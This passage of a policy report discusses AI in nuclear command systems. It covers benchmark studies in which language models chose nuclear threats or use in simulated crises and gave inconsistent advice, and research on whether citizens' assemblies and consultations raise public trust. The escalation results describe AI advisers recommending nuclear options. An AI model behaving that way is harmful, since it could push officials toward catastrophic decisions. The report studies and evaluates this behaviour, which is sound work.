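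*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test and collected many more answers. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, wrote 151 scenarios, then varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 questions. They put each question to eight models five times, shuffling the multiple-choice options each time.

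In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose use less than 2% of the time. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because countries have different doctrines and may have reason to act differently.

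A less noticed result, that the models' answers were inconsistent, may be more useful to officials. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An officer who consulted such a model once could not tell that it might give different advice if asked again.

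Nuclear use occurred in 95% of one study's games and under 2% of the other's answers. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of whole games and the second is a share of single answers. Games in the first study averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the difference must come from the models or the test design, including whether an opponent hits back and whether there is pressure to win. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the age of the models cannot be the whole explanation.

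Researchers have not yet separated these causes. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute and argued that the source of the escalation is still unknown. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They cite an earlier wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but it did not include nuclear options. The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate differences between models. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

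News coverage can distort such findings before they reach officials. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents backed down 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In Payne's paper, the 25% figure also includes responses to nuclear threats and alerts, and opponents backed down 18% of the time after actual use.

A procurement office could still apply the results with little effort. It could ask a model the same question repeatedly, change the order of the options, add a deadline, and reject software whose advice swings between nuclear and conventional responses. The office would have to test the system it meant to buy, because military data and special instructions may change how a model behaves, and outsiders cannot run those tests without access to the system.

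No public record shows that a government has changed its policy on nuclear AI because of these studies. In May 2026, less than three months after Payne's paper appeared, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on its classified networks. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) quotes the Pentagon's aim to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". The agreements do not show that officials ignored the research, since officials may have run similar tests in secret. The studies are good evidence that outsiders can find relevant faults in AI models, but not yet that finding them improves nuclear decisions.

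## Whether participation raises public trust

Even if outside scrutiny rarely changes nuclear decisions, a government might hope that it makes people trust those decisions more. That hope assumes that people who take part come to trust the government more, that people who only hear about their participation do too, and that more trust is good. Researchers have studied participation and trust in areas such as local budgets, transport and civilian AI, but apparently not in nuclear weapons policy.

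### People who take part

The strongest evidence is about how participation affects the people who take part. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs (2024) combined 100 quantitative studies, published between 1980 and 2020, of schemes that give citizens more say. Members of citizens' assemblies and similar bodies gained knowledge, reasoning skills and confidence in their ability to deal with politics, and their political attitudes became more positive. Other kinds of participation also seemed to help, but too few researchers had studied them to be sure. "Political attitudes" covers more than trust, so the review does not show how much participants' trust in government rose.

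People who accept an invitation to an assembly may differ from those who refuse, so comparisons between them are unreliable. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* used Lisbon's random selection of assembly members as a natural experiment. Two full days of discussion increased participants' knowledge of the issues and their belief that government listens to citizens. That belief is close to trust but not the same, since a person can think officials listen and still doubt their competence.

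Even a large effect on participants would hardly change national opinion, because an assembly of 100 would include about one British adult in half a million. Governments that want the whole country to trust them more need the assembly to raise trust among people who did not take part.

### People who only hear about it

The evidence here is much weaker. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet) reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, on whether the effects of such bodies last and whether they reach non-participants. It described the evidence for most of these effects as tentative. *Innovations in Democratic Governance* (Michels, 2011) found that only participants noticed the benefits.

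Participation could plausibly also raise trust among people who don't take part. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders are more likely to support an assembly and its conclusions when they see its members as people like themselves. Choosing members by lot should encourage this. A panel of retired officers and scientists with security clearances might understand NC3 far better, but would gain less public support in this way.

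A Dutch thesis suggests that news of public participation may not reach people who distrust politicians. Jelle Turkenburg studied three neighbourhood budgeting schemes and a provincial citizens' assembly, according to the University of Twente's *Citizen participation does not resolve political mistrust* (2026). About three-quarters of the people surveyed were broadly aware of the scheme in their area, but often knew only that a vote had taken place. Those who knew about it tended to follow politics or trust politicians already. In most of the cases, greater awareness did not lead to greater political trust.

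An assembly on nuclear warning might get more press coverage than a neighbourhood budget, but it would probably have the same difficulty reaching people who distrust the government. Someone who suspects the government of lying about nuclear weapons is unlikely to read an official report on how well it consulted people.

### When officials reject the advice

Consultation can also lower trust. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) reports an experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Some participants read an invented newspaper article in which 50 citizens chosen by lot advised the Flemish government on how to spend €10 million on transport. The citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither, depending on the version of the article. Other participants read that the government had decided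 without a citizens' assembly.

The table gives the differences from a government that decided after internal discussion only, on seven-point scales.

| | Government adopted both recommendations | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the government generally | No significant difference | 0.24 lower |
| Trust in its decisions on transport | 0.20 higher | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness of the process | 0.64 higher | 0.64 lower |
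| Willingness to accept the decision | 0.45 higher | 0.53 lower |

Adopting only one recommendation also seemed to lower scores, by 0.15 to 0.32 points compared with having no assembly. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because partial adoption is common. They cite a count of 55 real assemblies and similar bodies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%.

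Combining those shares with the experiment's results suggests that trust in the government's decisions on the subject would fall by roughly 0.02 to 0.11 points on average. That is close to zero, and the calculation treats promising to adopt a policy as equivalent to carrying it out. Still, it gives a government little reason to expect that holding an assembly will make it more trusted.

Van Dijk and Lefevere's explanation for the losses is that asking for advice raises expectations. They describe an earlier experiment by the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, in which another person divided $20 with each participant and always kept $17. Participants who could comment beforehand thought the decision less fair than those who could not, although all received $3.

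The Flemish participants were older, better educated and more interested in politics than the general population, and they answered questions immediately after reading about an imaginary case. The effects might fade within days. They might also be larger for a real decision that people cared about more than bicycle lanes. The experiment did not test whether a good explanation softens the disappointment of having advice rejected, which a defence ministry would most need to know if it expected to reject some.

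### Three national consultations on AI

Real consultations on AI have attracted few people and given them little feedback. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a national plan for using AI ethically, and the United States about the risks of AI models that anyone can download and modify.

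| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comments | June to August 2023 | Nine days in early 2024 | February to March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 74% |
| Official response | A report linking comments to planned actions | A final plan six days later that identified no changes | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it |

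The consultations drew about one submission for every 50,000 people in Australia, 700,000 in Colombia and one million in the United States. The governments did little to advertise them, and the American one contained 52 sub-questions. One respondent in Colombia complained that the draft plan was hard to find.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and an online meeting with 345 participants, answered particular submissions and set up a temporary expert group that commenters had helped inspire. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them, but they had only six days to do so, and the final plan kept the draft's structure and content.

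The two researchers think such consultations are unlikely to build trust. This is an inference, because they studied what governments did and didn't measure public trust before and after the consultations. The Flemish experiment supports it, though. They also cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. People with such low expectations may not feel betrayed when officials ignore them, but they have little reason to take part.

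A consultation on NC3 could easily repeat these faults. Officials would have to leave out the most interesting facts, and most of the people best able to answer technical questions would be contractors and former officers.

### Trust in secret security work

British research on intelligence agencies is closer to the nuclear case because these agencies also work in secret. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security commissioned a survey and a citizens' panel on how the agencies process personal data, including by automated means. The survey covered 3,035 adults in the autumn of 2024, according to Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025). Of these, 79% supported the agencies collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, according to a press release carried by EuropaWire (2025).

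People were much less willing to support predictive tools. Computer Weekly reported that only one in ten backed their use by national security agencies, and that people worried about accuracy and fairness. This suggests that people can support an agency's purpose without supporting every tool it might use. Similarly, a citizen could want a reliable warning of nuclear attack but object to software that predicts an enemy's intentions.

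The Alan Turing Institute's *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* found that people considered strong oversight a top priority but knew very little about existing oversight. The researchers expect that telling people about it would significantly increase trust. Turkenburg's finding on awareness is less hopeful, but the two may be compatible because learning that an oversight body exists is different from learning that one's neighbours have voted on a budget.

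The advice to publicise oversight would be harder to follow for nuclear weapons. British intelligence agencies have an independent commissioner who publishes annual reports, but the group that audits Britain's nuclear deterrent is secretive. To gain trust this way, the Ministry of Defence would first have to create or reveal some oversight of its warning and command software.

### How worried people are about AI

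Recent polls show widespread concern, but they are about AI in general, not its use in nuclear systems. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people. In that poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

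Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

These figures fit a demand for stricter rules at least as well as a demand for consultation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In Britain, the social research institute NatCen found that about seven in ten people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it. Neither result shows that people want to help write the rules.

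The AP-NORC poll also found that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI. This suggests that many would distrust an assembly organised by a president or governing party, which is one reason to have an independent body organise it.

### When trust is worth having

Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. Americans who believed what officials told the press about the false alarm of November 1979 were wrong to do so. If people trust a faulty warning system, legislators and journalists have less reason to look for the fault. The UK Government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) sets the aim of "justified trust". Others treat trust mainly as a means to something else, such as the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, which is subtitled "building public trust to accelerate adoption", although faster adoption is a benefit only where the AI works.

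A calculation with invented numbers shows how much trust a citizens' panel could justify. Suppose half of all proposed warning programs are sound and half have a serious fault. A panel that sees only public documents approves 90% of the sound programs and 80% of the faulty ones, because it cannot detect most of the faults. Its approval should raise an observer's confidence that a program is sound from 50% to about 53%. If reviewers with security clearances reported to the panel, and it still approved 90% of the sound programs but only 30% of the faulty ones, its approval should raise that confidence to 75%.

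A newspaper reader who read only that "citizens approved the new system" could not tell these two panels apart, so might trust both equally. A panel can therefore increase trust far more than it increases safety. Researchers studying whether participation is worthwhile should ask whether trust rises at all and whether it rises more when the system is sound.

Governments also need public trust less for nuclear warning than for many other policies. A radar works whether or not the public trusts it, unlike a vaccination campaign, which fails if people refuse the vaccine. Trust helps a defence ministry chiefly by making funding and political permission easier to get. This can benefit the public if distrust would otherwise block software that prevents false alarms, but it also gives officials a reason to want public approval for systems that do not deserve it.

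### Participation as a way to win consent

Critics of consultation worry that governments use it to win consent for plans they have already made. Some of the people Turkenburg interviewed called this "pseudocracy", and one complained of having a say over "a patch of grass". The equivalent in nuclear policy might be asking citizens whether a human should make the final decision to launch. Citizens would almost certainly say yes, and the government would agree. Ministers could then call their policy publicly endorsed while remaining free to buy any decision-support software. Officials could similarly misuse the House of Lords' call for "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons by seeking endorsement without allowing for a refusal.

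Turkenburg wants authorities to consult on decisions that matter, with enough money behind them, and to explain beforehand what citizens can and cannot influence. *Power Beyond the Ballot* (Smith, 2005), a survey of 57 ways of involving citizens, emphasises real influence, feedback from policymakers and independent organisers. These safeguards lead to three main conditions for nuclear AI.

- **A real question.** Officials should ask while they can still change their plans. Whether software may merge sensor reports is a real question before the ministry signs the contract, and much less of one afterwards. Ministers could show that they were serious by naming the purchase or rule that the answer might alter.
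- **Published advice.** The organisers should publish the recommendations in full before the government responds. Anyone could then compare them with the final policy and see which ones officials had dropped.
- **A reasoned official reply.** "We have considered your views" would not count. "We will merge the reports but keep the originals on a second screen, because officers need both" would.

These conditions make manipulation easier to detect but cannot rule it out. A government could use a private poll to choose a real question whose answer it expects to like. Letting the assembly add its own questions would make this harder.

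Giving citizens' assemblies binding power would prevent officials from ignoring them, but much of the public seems not to want assemblies to have that power. Bächtiger and colleagues ran the same experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland (*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*). People found assemblies moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power. They preferred large assemblies or recommendations backed by large majorities. People who distrusted politicians but trusted their fellow citizens were more willing to give assemblies power.

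Secrecy makes the reasoned reply the hardest condition to meet, because the true reason for rejecting a recommendation may be a weakness that an enemy could exploit. If the minister says only that national security prevents an explanation, the public may react as the Flemish participants did to a government that adopted neither recommendation. Legislators with security clearances could read the full reason and say publicly whether it supported the decision. Researchers could test whether this helps by repeating the Flemish experiment with a nuclear example. Some readers would see a refusal with no reason, others a refusal on grounds of national security, and others that same national security refusal with confirmation from an opposition legislator who has security clearance.
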